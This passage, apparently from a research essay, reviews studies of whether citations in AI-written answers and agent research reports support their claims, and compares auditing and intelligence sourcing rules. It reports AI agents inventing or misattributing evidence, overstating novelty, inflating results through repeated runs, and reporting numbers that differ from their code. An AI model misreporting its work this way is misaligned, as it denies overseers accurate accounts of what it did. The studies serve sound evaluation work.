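| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
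|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

YouChat, which often gave no citations, pulls the average recall down a lot. The other three systems average 65.0%.

The system with the best precision seemed the least useful, and the one with the worst seemed the most useful. Four systems are too few to establish a general rule, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Bing Chat, the most precise system, often copied or closely paraphrased its sources, and a copied sentence almost always matches the page it came from. When they asked it whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied and correctly cited passages about biological evolution, which didn't answer the question.

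### Checking every statement against every source

These search engines are long out of date. For *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested newer systems in August 2025, including "deep research" agents, which search the web for a while and then write a long report with citations. The researchers also checked each statement against every source the system listed, whether or not the statement cited it.

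They split each answer into statements and fill in two tables, each with one row per statement and one column per source. A tick in the first table means that the statement cites the source. A tick in the second means that the source supports the statement. In their example, an answer has seven statements and five sources. The first table has seven ticks, the second has ten, and four ticks are in the same place in both:

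```
citation accuracy     = ticks in both / ticks in first table
                      = 4 / 7  = 57%

citation thoroughness = ticks in both / ticks in second table
                      = 4 / 10 = 40%
```

For instance, the first statement cites source 1, but source 4 also supports it, so the system missed one possible citation. Thoroughness is close to the usual meaning of recall. Low thoroughness isn't always a problem, since a reader may need only one good source.

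Venkit and colleagues used 303 questions, some about public debates and some from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The table leaves out three older search engines.

| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Relevant statements without support in any listed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat, deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
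| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5, web search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

YouChat has high thoroughness although three-quarters of its relevant statements have no support. This is possible because thoroughness ignores statements that no source supports.

Some of the other figures are hard to accept. The paper's text gives Gemini an accuracy of 40.3%, but its table gives 50.3%. Perplexity's average report had about seven relevant statements, and if 97.5% of them lacked support, only about one report in six contained a supported one. Yet the average report also had about six citations, and 58% of them were supposedly correct. Perhaps most of the correct citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant, although Venkit and colleagues describe those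 statements as mainly introductions and conclusions without factual content.

The judge was a language model, GPT-5 by default, so it also graded answers from GPT-5. It made about 80,000 decisions about whether sources supported claims. People also made 100 of these decisions, and the correlation between their decisions and the model's was 0.62, which Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement.

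### Working links to pages that don't support the sentence

Onweller and colleagues, who work at the accounting firm PwC, tested 14 models on research questions from two existing benchmarks. Each model searched the web and wrote a report. An ordinary program then extracted the citations, fetched the pages and paired each page with the sentences that cited it. Every pair got three separate scores of 0 or 1:

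- **Link works:** the page opens and has readable content.
- **Relevant content:** a language model judges that the page is about the same topic as the sentence.
- **Fact check:** a language model compares the facts, figures and dates in the sentence with the page. The pair fails if the page contradicts them or leaves them out, or if the judge is unsure.

The table shows seven of the eleven leading models, including the best and worst on the fact check.

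| Model | Link works | Relevant content | Fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who only checks that a link opens a page about the right subject will rarely notice a problem. The three open-weight models scored between 24% and 51% on the fact check, and for most questions they didn't produce a report with valid citations. Newer models didn't always score higher. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than 20 points below Opus 4.5.

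The fact check is stricter than citation precision because it scores each page separately. If two pages support a sentence only when combined, both should fail. In the bridge example, page A would pass and the other four citations would fail, for a score of 20% instead of 60%. The program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Many people cite this way, but some of those sentences may not have come from that page.

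Onweller and colleagues then changed how much two of the models could search. They capped the number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits, at seven different levels. These are the fact-check scores for five of them:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

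The score fell by an average of 42 percentage points as the number of calls rose from 2 to 150. The other two scores stayed above 92% at every level. Onweller and colleagues suspect that a model that has read many pages becomes overloaded with information and mixes up which fact came from which page.

That may be right, but the test doesn't rule out other causes. A model that searches longer may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. With only two calls, a model can't cite many pages, so the first row may be based on few citations. Most of GPT-5.4's decline also came between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150, with a drop of less than 9 points between 10 and 100 calls.

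The result still matters for agents that run experiments, because they also accumulate files as they work. After a night of training runs, an agent has many more similar files it could mix up than after the first run.

### How far to trust the judge

Few people would check tens of thousands of citations by hand, so the newer studies use language models to judge them. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges on citations with known answers. Their F1 scores for factual support ranged from 0.649 to 0.750. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but the uncertainty ranges of all eight overlapped, so the test can't show that any judge was better than the others. The citations were deliberately difficult, and only 18.4% had full factual support.

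Judging errors bias the results as well as adding noise. Suppose a judge recognises 80% of good citations and wrongly approves 10% of bad ones. A system with 90% good citations would score 73%, while one with 20% would score 24%. The judge would underrate the better system, overrate the worse one and shrink the gap between them from 70 points to 49.

The software around the judge can cause larger errors. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes a case in which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on a customer-service test. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grading program, and the software recorded the ungraded attempts as failures. Grading them under the test's own rule closed the gap.

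Researchers who test citations face a similar choice when a page won't load. Venkit and colleagues left out such pages, about 15% of the total. If they had counted citations to those pages as failures, and if the citations were spread evenly over all the pages, GPT-5's citation accuracy in deep research would have been about 67% instead of 79.1%.

### Kosmos and its 102 statements

Kosmos, made by Edison Scientific, comes closer to the classifier example because it analyses data as well as reading papers. A scientist gives it a dataset and a goal, and it works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, its agents execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. They save summaries in a shared record that Kosmos uses to plan the next tasks and write its reports. Every statement in those reports cites a paper or a notebook (a file that stores code and its output).

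For *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), scientists judged 102 statements from three reports. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of several findings | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The 79.4% figure is the share of statements that scientists found to be true, not the share of citations that support their statements. Mitchener and colleagues didn't show the scientists the cited code or papers. The scientists ran their own analyses or searched the literature, and marked a statement "supported" if they reached the same result.

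The share of links that support their statements could be higher or lower than 79.4%. It could be lower because a true statement may cite the wrong notebook. For example, if somebody retrained the classifier with run 7's settings and got 91.4%, S2 would count as accurate even if its link led to the result file of run 8. The share could be higher because a notebook may contain exactly what the report claims even though a scientist using a different method gets another result.

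The low figure for synthesis rests on only 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Still, the figure fits the general pattern that claims are harder to support when they go beyond one result. In one project, Kosmos analyzed data on brain samples from cooled mice and closely reproduced the researchers' measurements. It then concluded that the cells were recycling certain molecules instead of making new ones. The dataset showed how much of these molecules the cells contained but not how fast the cells made them, so it couldn't settle the question. A link to the notebook would lead to real calculations that don't establish the conclusion.

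### Agents on 100 research tasks

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (August 2026), Fei, Liu and colleagues compared AI agents' reports with the agents' files. They turned published papers from seven scientific fields into 100 tasks. Eight agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, attempted each task once. An AI judge then read the code, logs, data and report from each of the 800 runs and looked for 45 kinds of failure. It had to support each finding with something checkable, such as a line number or an exact value.

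In 60.5% of the runs, the judge found a "report-code traceability gap", Fei and colleagues' term for a claim in the report that nobody could trace to the code or logs. Some of these gaps may be misattributed numbers like those in *Beyond fabrication*.

One agent, based on GPT-5 mini, estimated the energy use of a small neural network, then pruned half of its connections and reported that the pruned version used about 596 picojoules. But the agent's results file gives 1,191.4 picojoules for both versions. The agent had apparently halved the number while writing, assuming that the hardware would skip the missing connections. The report mentioned that assumption, so the number had some basis, but no program had calculated it, and the energy saving came only from the assumption.

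The judge also found citations that didn't support their sentence in 19.0% of runs. In one report, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed that certain minerals deep in the Earth weaken earthquake waves, but the research it cited linked the weakening to temperature. The source was real and on topic, so it would probably pass a relevance check.

All eight agents made unsupported claims at about the same rate, but they differed widely in how often they invented evidence. The judge found made-up or untraceable evidence in 13 of the 100 runs by the agent based on GLM-5.2 and in 61 of the 100 by the agent based on GPT-5 mini. Fei and colleagues point out that the agents had the files needed to refute most of the false claims in their own folders but hadn't compared them with the report.

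The 60.5% is the share of runs with at least one gap, so it doesn't mean that most claims in these reports were untraceable. If a report has 50 claims and errors are independent, an error rate of just under 2% per claim would produce at least one gap in 60.5% of reports.

The judge agreed fairly well with experts on 50 runs, with a precision of 85.4% and a recall of 80.7% across all failure types. Fei and colleagues don't give separate figures for traceability gaps. The experts had refined the definitions on the same 50 runs, so agreement on new runs may be lower.

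### Overstated results

A report can also mislead even when each of its claims matches the files. For example, in Epoch AI's InnovationEval in October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 overstated the novelty of their methods in their write-ups and inflated their results by repeating runs. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of the inflation was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

Citation precision and recall don't penalise a report for leaving out runs that would change the reader's mind, so they would hardly detect selective reporting.

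### Why there is no single figure

It is tempting to put these results in a row and look for a trend, perhaps from 74.5% in 2023 to somewhere between 39% and 77% in 2026. That would suggest that citations have barely improved or have got worse. But the studies count different things:

| Study | What it counts | What the judge sees | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Citations in short answers | The cited web pages | People | 74.5% right |
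| Venkit and colleagues | Citations in answers and reports | Pages the system listed | Language model | 31% to 79% right |
| Onweller and colleagues | Pairs of a sentence and a cited page | The cited web page | Language model | 39% to 77% right |
| Mitchener and colleagues | Statements | No cited source | Scientists | 79.4% true |
| Fei and colleagues | Whole runs | Code, logs, data and report | AI agent | 60.5% with a gap |

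The 2023 systems wrote short answers and often copied from their sources, while the models in the 2026 test wrote long reports. Liu and colleagues also gave credit when pages jointly supported a sentence. The reference check in the 75-paper audit of ScientistOne and its rivals tested only whether the cited works exist. To measure a trend, researchers would need to use the same questions, saved copies of the same pages and the same judge for old and new models.

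The models in these tests are also older than the best current ones, and comparable citation scores for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 don't seem to be public yet. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative forum post from November, reports that Fable 5.2 sometimes described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code. This suggests the problem hasn't disappeared, but it doesn't show how common it is.

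None of the five studies measured how often an agent's link to a diff, log or result file supports the sentence it belongs to, which is what a reader of the classifier report would want to know. Researchers could measure this with existing methods by collecting such links from many agents' reports, showing people each claim with the linked file, and applying the "according to" test. They would have to score links for simple values like S2 separately from links for means, causes and absences, because a report full of simple values could get a high average even if its main conclusion had no support.

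## Does a supporting source show where the statement came from?

The result file of run 7 supports S2 even if the agent post-rationalized, meaning it took the number from an earlier message and found the file afterwards. Some systems post-rationalize by design, because they write the whole answer first and then search for sources. Others write citations along with the text, and may or may not have used the sources they cite.

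Wallat and colleagues suggest two experiments that could show whether a model used the document it cites. If somebody changes the relevant information in the document, the answer should change, or at least the way the model arrives at it. If somebody adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tried adding irrelevant material, using Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer trained to answer from documents. The test has four steps:

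1. The model answers a question from five Wikipedia passages and cites them.
2. The researchers take a few words that carry a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and add them to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in place of the original. If the altered passage comes from a random document, the researchers add it as a sixth.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for those words.

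When the altered passage came from a random document, the model cited it in 12% of cases. The rate was 55% for passages that the first answer had cited for something else, and 57% for passages that the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited. These figures cover only the 63% to 70% of new answers in which the old words reappeared.

The highest rate, 57%, is the share of doctored passages that were cited in the one of three set-ups that most encouraged citing them. The paper's summary describes this as "up to 57% of the citations" lacking faithfulness, which could be mistaken for an error rate in ordinary use.

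### A reproduction with a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with smaller models in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026). (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering using retrieved documents.) In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still there.

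Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often a model cites the chosen passage when no words have been planted in it, and subtracted this control rate. In their main version, they plant the words in a passage that the first answer didn't cite for the claim. The control rate is then zero, because without the planted words the prompt is the same as the original, and the models always choose the most likely next word, so they repeat their first answer.

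The control is more informative in the other versions. When a passage from a different question replaced one of the five, the models cited it without any planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases. Another version used passages chosen because they were already cited for another sentence, so the base model cited all of them without planting. After planting, it cited 79% to 90% of them, if any citation in the answer counted. That high rate therefore doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues reported no control without planting for their 55%.

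The reproduction compared four models with 7 billion parameters each. The base model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the other three are search agents that their developers made from it by rewarding correct final answers. The table shows how often the planted words attracted the citation in the main version:

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
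| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training on correct answers brought no detectable improvement, as expected, since the reward doesn't depend on the citation. A small benefit is still possible because the study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more. The only clear difference was that R-Search did 3 points worse than the base model on RAGTruth.

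All four models received the same five passages, which keeps the comparison fair. However, the three agents had learned to run their own searches, and an agent that chooses which files to open may cite differently. The models also declined to answer between 15% and 52% of the questions, depending on the model and question set, and the test covers only the questions they answered.

### What a moved citation shows

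After planting, the altered passage contains words from the claim. The cartoon summary mentions the Joker and now ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", so a careless reader could take it for a source. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing such a passage could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages, but they didn't check by hand how often this interpretation applies.

The moved citation also belongs to a new answer, so it doesn't show that the model ignored the article about Ledger the first time. A citation that stays the same doesn't show that the model used the passage either, since a model that answers from memory may cite the best match both times.

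The test therefore measures how easily matching words lead to a citation, and it can't be used to estimate the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Sensitivity to wording is still a weakness, because an agent's folder is full of files with nearly the same words and the agent could easily link S2 to the wrong run.

### Changing the source

The other experiment, changing the information itself, gives more direct evidence. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) had models answer questions from retrieved passages, replaced a value in every passage with a false one, and asked again. A model that repeats the false value, as one did when it wrote that the first iPhone came out in 1967, has used the passages. A model that gives the original value has relied on what it learned in training.

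The model kept the original value in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that the test could decide. Among five models of one family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters added a citation to 89% to 100% of these answers from memory, about as often as to their other answers.

The rate depends on how the researchers change the value. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 4.6% when they moved a date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A model that doesn't repeat an absurd date may have read the passage and rejected the date as implausible. The 14-billion-parameter model often reported the false value but added that the source looked wrong. An early version of the test changed the text but not the titles, so a model could still find the true value in a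 title. Fixing this lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Abbas and colleagues also report that an automatic support check could not tell answers from memory apart from answers based on the passages. They argue that this is unavoidable because a model picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. That is true of ordinary citations, but their experiment doesn't demonstrate it. They had removed the true value from the passages, so a competent check should have rejected the answers from memory. The result is better evidence that the small verifiers they used were weak than that every support check has this limit.

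### Removing sources

Researchers can also remove sources and measure how the output changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, divide the material given to a model into sources, usually sentences. They remove a random half or so and calculate how likely the model would be to write the same statement from what is left. After repeating this, often 32 times, they fit a simple formula:

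```
log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + sum of the weights of the remaining sources
```

Here *p* is the probability of the statement and *b* is a constant. A source gets a large weight if removing it makes the statement much less likely. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a text with 98 sentences.

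The method predicted the effect of removing sources at least as well as the alternatives the researchers tried. It also ranked planted malicious instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But it takes about 32 times as much computation, and it requires the model's word probabilities, which companies often don't make available.

Duplicates cause a more basic problem. The accuracy of run 7 may be in its result file, in the last line of its log and in the agent's messages. Removing one copy changes little if the model can use another. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, tested this on questions about long documents that state the needed fact more than once. For 41% to 56% of the questions a model had answered correctly, it still answered correctly when they hid the officially marked location, but not when they hid every known copy. The samples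 were small (25 to 32 questions per model). Hiding every copy shows that the model needed the fact, but not which copy it read.

Knowledge from training has the same effect as a copy that nobody can remove. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that a supporting source may get a low score if the model already knows the fact. Abbas and colleagues used ContextCite to distinguish answers given from memory from other answers. It scored 0.507, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained models on one set of texts, then mixed passages from it with unseen ones. The best of four context attribution methods was right 52% of the time when telling the two kinds apart. This test is less direct than the ContextCite one because the labels recorded what the model had trained on, not what it used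 for the answer.

ContextCite can also miss a source when one sentence follows from another. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the sentence before it, so removing the original source may hardly affect it. S4 could have the same problem, because the agent writes it right after S3.

Agents work in many steps, so the removal has to happen at the right one. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes deleting one document from an agent's search results and replaying the run from that step, with the earlier steps unchanged. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports tests in which three agents lost access to a record that was decisive for an action. They took the action 37 to 45 percentage points less often, but still took it in about half of the cases. Agents evidently respond to their records, but a record's presence in the transcript doesn't show that the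 decision depended on it.

### Looking inside the model

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, June 2026) looked in a model's internal activity for the cause of a citation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received each question twice, once with a sentence containing the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. The researchers copied parts of the internal activity from one run into the other (activation patching) and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence.

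Many parts of the network contributed to the citation. Activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was especially important, although the question was the same in both runs. Copying that activity was enough to restore or remove the citation, which suggests that the model marks a name that has already appeared in the document. Activity at the answer itself mattered less than the researchers had expected. They conclude that matching names may trigger a citation, through a process that runs alongside the one producing the answer.

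The evidence for matching names is fairly strong, because Van Dort and Heuss could also control the behaviour. Strengthening the relevant parts by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations. But the unrelated sentences were about other subjects, so matching names was enough to do the task well. A harder test would use a sentence about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. They also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't show that the two processes are separate. They studied one model, mostly with a single document at a time.

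In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) studied longer reports by two Llama models and found that correct citations came with stronger activity in the parts of the network associated with stored knowledge. They labelled citations by whether the source supported the statement, not by where the statement came from, but their result is a reason not to treat memory and reading as alternatives. A model that can produce a fact from memory can still follow the source. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model could produce 220 of the values without any passages, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of them.

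### Testing S2

An agent's report is in one way easier to test than an answer about Berlin or the iPhone. The agent can't have learned the accuracy of run 7 in training, so any other source of that number must be in its folder or transcript.

To run the test, somebody copies the folder and changes the accuracy in `run-7.json` from 0.914 to 0.919, a plausible value that doesn't match any other run. The agent then restarts from the point just before it wrote the report. If the agent relies on the result files, S2 should now give 91.9%, and the second mean in S3 should be 91.3% instead of 91.2%.

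| Copies changed | Run 7 in the new report | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Result file | 91.9% | The number depends on the file |
| Result file | 91.4% | The agent used the log or an earlier message |
| Result file | Both, with a comment | The agent compared the copies |
| Every known copy | 91.4% | The tester missed a copy |

The tester should repeat this several times, with and without the change, because an agent rarely writes the same report twice. The results describe how the agent tends to write reports, but they can't prove how it wrote the original. For example, an agent might write 91.4% from an earlier message, check the file and correct the number to 91.9%. The file would then determine the number even though the agent hadn't started from it, which is just as good for the reader.

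The same idea works for S5. Somebody could change the evaluation code in the second of the four commits and see whether the agent still reports that no evaluation code changed. If it does, it probably never looked at that commit.

None of the studies above ran such a test on an agent's report about its own experiments. If software inserts the numbers from the files, as with symbolic references, their origin is already known, so the test is unnecessary.

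### When the origin matters

Support is enough for checking a single fact such as S2. The value of run 7's result file as evidence depends on how the evaluation program made the file, so Abbas and colleagues go too far when they argue that a passage lacks "confirmatory power" if it did not produce the claim. People often remember a fact first and look up a reference afterwards, and that doesn't make the reference weaker evidence.

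But an agent that looks for a source to match what it has already written can hide a conflict between sources. Suppose the log of run 7 shows 90.4% and the result file shows 91.4%. If the agent has written 91.4%, it will link the result file, and a reader who follows the link won't see that the log differs.

A statement's origin also matters to someone who checks ten links out of a hundred and trusts the rest. If the agent copies its numbers from the files it links to, ten good links are a reason to trust the other ninety. But if it finds the files afterwards, the good links mainly show that it can find matches. Matches are easy to find: Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately made numbers wrong, and 88% of the wrong numbers still occurred somewhere in the folders they examined.

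Corrections also depend on where the statement came from. If someone fixes a bug in the evaluation program and replaces the result file of run 7, a faithful link shows that S2 needs to change. But if the agent took the number from an old message, it may write 91.4% again in the next version of the report and link it to the new file, which contains a different number.

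## What do auditors and intelligence analysts require of a source?

Auditors and intelligence analysts faced similar problems long before AI agents existed. An auditor checks accounts that a company's own managers prepared, and an analyst often relies on sources who may be mistaken or lying. Both professions have detailed rules about what a source must show and who must be able to follow it.

### Source citations in US intelligence

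A report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026 claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an analyst had used AI to help prepare the report and had misidentified the cargo, and American forces came close to boarding the ship.

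A commander who reads such a report needs to know whether the words "nuclear components" come from a shipping document or from somebody's interpretation of one. Two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, are meant to make the difference clear. Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets out three ways to describe sources. The last column applies them to the classifier report.

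| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | A numbered endnote with the source's producer, title, date and a unique identifier | `run-7.json`, with its hash |
| Source descriptor | What affects the quality of this source, such as its age, access, bias or possible deception | "The agent could edit this file." |
| Source summary statement | The strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together, and where they agree or conflict | "All ten accuracies come from one evaluation program, so a bug could affect them all." |

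The directive requires the first two and strongly encourages the third. The summary statement may be the most useful addition to an agent's report, because a weakness that all the files share is hard to see from any single link.

Directive 206 requires analysts to cite a source whenever a specific judgment depends on it. Further reading goes in a separate, optional list. The directive also tells analysts to cite the most original source that has the information in a usable form. Someone who read a figure in a summary should therefore cite the document behind the summary. By the same rule, an agent that took the figure 91.4 from one of its own messages would be right to link the result file, provided it opened the file and compared the numbers.

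Analysts must explain a source's relevance in the text if it wouldn't be obvious to someone who opens the source. A settings file under S4 would need this explanation, because it matters only in combination with the results. Analysts must also keep a record of any source that may change or disappear, usually for at least a year. For an agent, that would include logs that the next run overwrites.

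The directive tells analysts to avoid exhaustive lists of sources and forbids them to add references just to show how widely they searched. That keeps a report readable, but the citations then don't show what the analyst looked at and left out, a gap that matters for AI reports.

### Separating information from judgment

Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), partly fills this gap by requiring analysts to acknowledge significant information that contradicts their judgments. It also requires them to distinguish between underlying information, assumptions and judgments. If an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst has to state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. The analyst should also assess plausible alternative explanations.

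Directive 203 defines the words analysts use for probability. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, for example, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Confidence is separate from probability and describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst may think an event very likely but have low confidence in that estimate because it rests on one old source. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them.

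### Working papers and tick marks

Auditors keep most of their evidence outside the report, in files known as working papers. These record what the auditors did, what they found and what they concluded. An auditor gives each paper a reference number, which other papers and the draft report can cite. Next to the figures, the auditor puts tick marks, small symbols that each stand for a check. A working paper for the second mean in S3 might look like this:

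```
W3   Accuracy of the runs with warm-up

run 6      90.8   a
run 7      91.4   a
run 8      91.0   a
run 9      91.1   a
run 10     91.7   a
total     456.0   b
mean       91.2   b    used in S3

a   agrees with the run's result file
b   recalculated

done by       agent, 4 December
reviewed by   J. Ortiz, 5 December
```

Anyone who doubts the 91.2% in the report can go to W3 and from there to the five files. If somebody corrects the accuracy of run 7, the note "used in S3" in the working paper shows which sentence has to change.

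The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The version of its documentation standard, *AS 1215* (2004), that takes effect on 15 December 2026 contains a test that would also suit AI reports. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job must be able to understand from the documentation what the team did, when, how thoroughly and with what results. The auditor must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it and when. The background notes to *AS 1215* trace the idea to an older standard for government audits.

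Unlike the "generic hearer" whom Rashkin and colleagues used to define support, the PCAOB's imaginary reader knows auditing and has studied the company's industry. For the classifier report, the equivalent would be a machine-learning researcher who has never seen the project. They could follow the argument for S4 without having learning rates explained, but would still need the settings of every run.

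Several other rules in AS 1215 address problems that agents have too:

- The papers must show that somebody actually performed the work. In *Beyond fabrication*, some agents hadn't run what they said they had.
- The auditors must keep information that contradicts their final conclusions on significant matters, along with what they did about it.
- If the papers turn out to be incomplete, an auditor's oral explanation isn't enough to prove that the work took place. It can only clarify written evidence.
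- After the file is final, nobody may delete anything from it. Additions need a date, a name and a reason.

Auditors must keep the audit file for seven years and complete it within 14 days of the report's release. The limit used to be 45 days (Federal Register, 2024). A shorter limit leaves less time to tidy up the evidence after signing. Software could apply a stricter rule to an AI agent by locking the files before the agent starts writing its report.

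Auditors in most other countries follow International Standard on Auditing 230 (ISA 230), which applies nearly the same experienced-outsider test. It explicitly requires auditors to document the significant professional judgments behind a conclusion as well as the evidence. Its time requirements are less strict, since auditors ordinarily complete the file within 60 days and keep it for at least five years.

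Both standards allow some things to be documented in less detail than others. Under AS 1215, the amount of documentation depends on factors such as the risk of error and how much judgment the work required. S2 would need a line in a working paper, while S4 and S5 would each need several pages.

### A stranger checks the draft

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has an experienced auditor who didn't work on the project check its drafts before publication. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* calls this referencing. The team first indexes the draft by writing a reference to a working paper next to each statement. The referencer then checks that facts, figures and dates are correct, that the evidence supports the findings, and that the conclusions follow logically from that evidence. The team then has to resolve the referencer's comments.

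This is probably the closest existing model for checking an agent's report, because it covers reasoning as well as numbers. A referencer would recalculate both means to check S3, and would ask whether anything besides the warm-up had changed to check S4. The referencer could be a person or another AI system, but a second copy of the agent would be a poor choice even if it hadn't seen the project, because it may make the same mistakes.

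The check starts from the sentences in the draft, however, and this limits what it can find.

### Vouching and tracing

To check a sale recorded in a company's accounts, an auditor can look for the delivery note behind it. This is called vouching. It catches sales that never took place, but not unpaid bills that the company left out of its accounts, because there is no entry to start from. To find those bills, the auditor has to start with documents such as suppliers' invoices and look for each one in the accounts, which is called tracing.

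| | Vouching | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | An entry in the accounts | A document |
| Looks for | The document behind the entry | The entry that should exist |
| Catches | Invented or inflated entries | Missing entries |
| For S3 | From 91.2% back to five result files | From every run the agent started to the mean |

("Tracing" has this narrower meaning only in auditing. In the rest of this subject it covers both directions.)

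A reader can use the links in an agent's report only for vouching, which means checking a statement against its source. If the agent reports only the best five of eight runs with the warm-up, the reader can check every link under S3 without learning about the other three.

To trace instead, the reader needs the job scheduler's list of all 13 runs, including the five without the warm-up. Checking even part of it would help. If the reader picks five of the 13 at random and looks for each in the report's calculations, the chance of missing all three omitted runs is:

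```
ways to pick 5 of the 10 reported runs      252
---------------------------------------- = ------ ≈ 0.20
ways to pick 5 of all 13 runs               1,287
```

So five quick checks would find an omission about 80% of the time, whereas opening all the links would never find one.

Tracing works only if the starting list is complete. Auditors like consecutively numbered documents because a gap shows that one is missing. Run numbers can serve the same purpose if the scheduler assigns them and the agent can't reuse or change them.

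A reader who checks only a sample should also record how they chose it. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who starts with invoice 452 and takes every 40th one after it. Someone else can use that description to find the same invoices and judge whether the sample was fair, which a note such as "checked several links" would not allow.

### S2 and S4 in each profession

An intelligence analyst would rewrite S2, "Run 7 reached 91.4% accuracy", so that the sentence names its source and an endnote describes it:

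```
According to the evaluation program's result file, run 7 had
91.4% accuracy on the test pictures at the end of training. [1]

[1] Evaluation program, commit 7be2. "run-7.json", hash c53a.
    4 December. One run. The program wrote the file
    automatically, but the agent could edit it afterwards.
```

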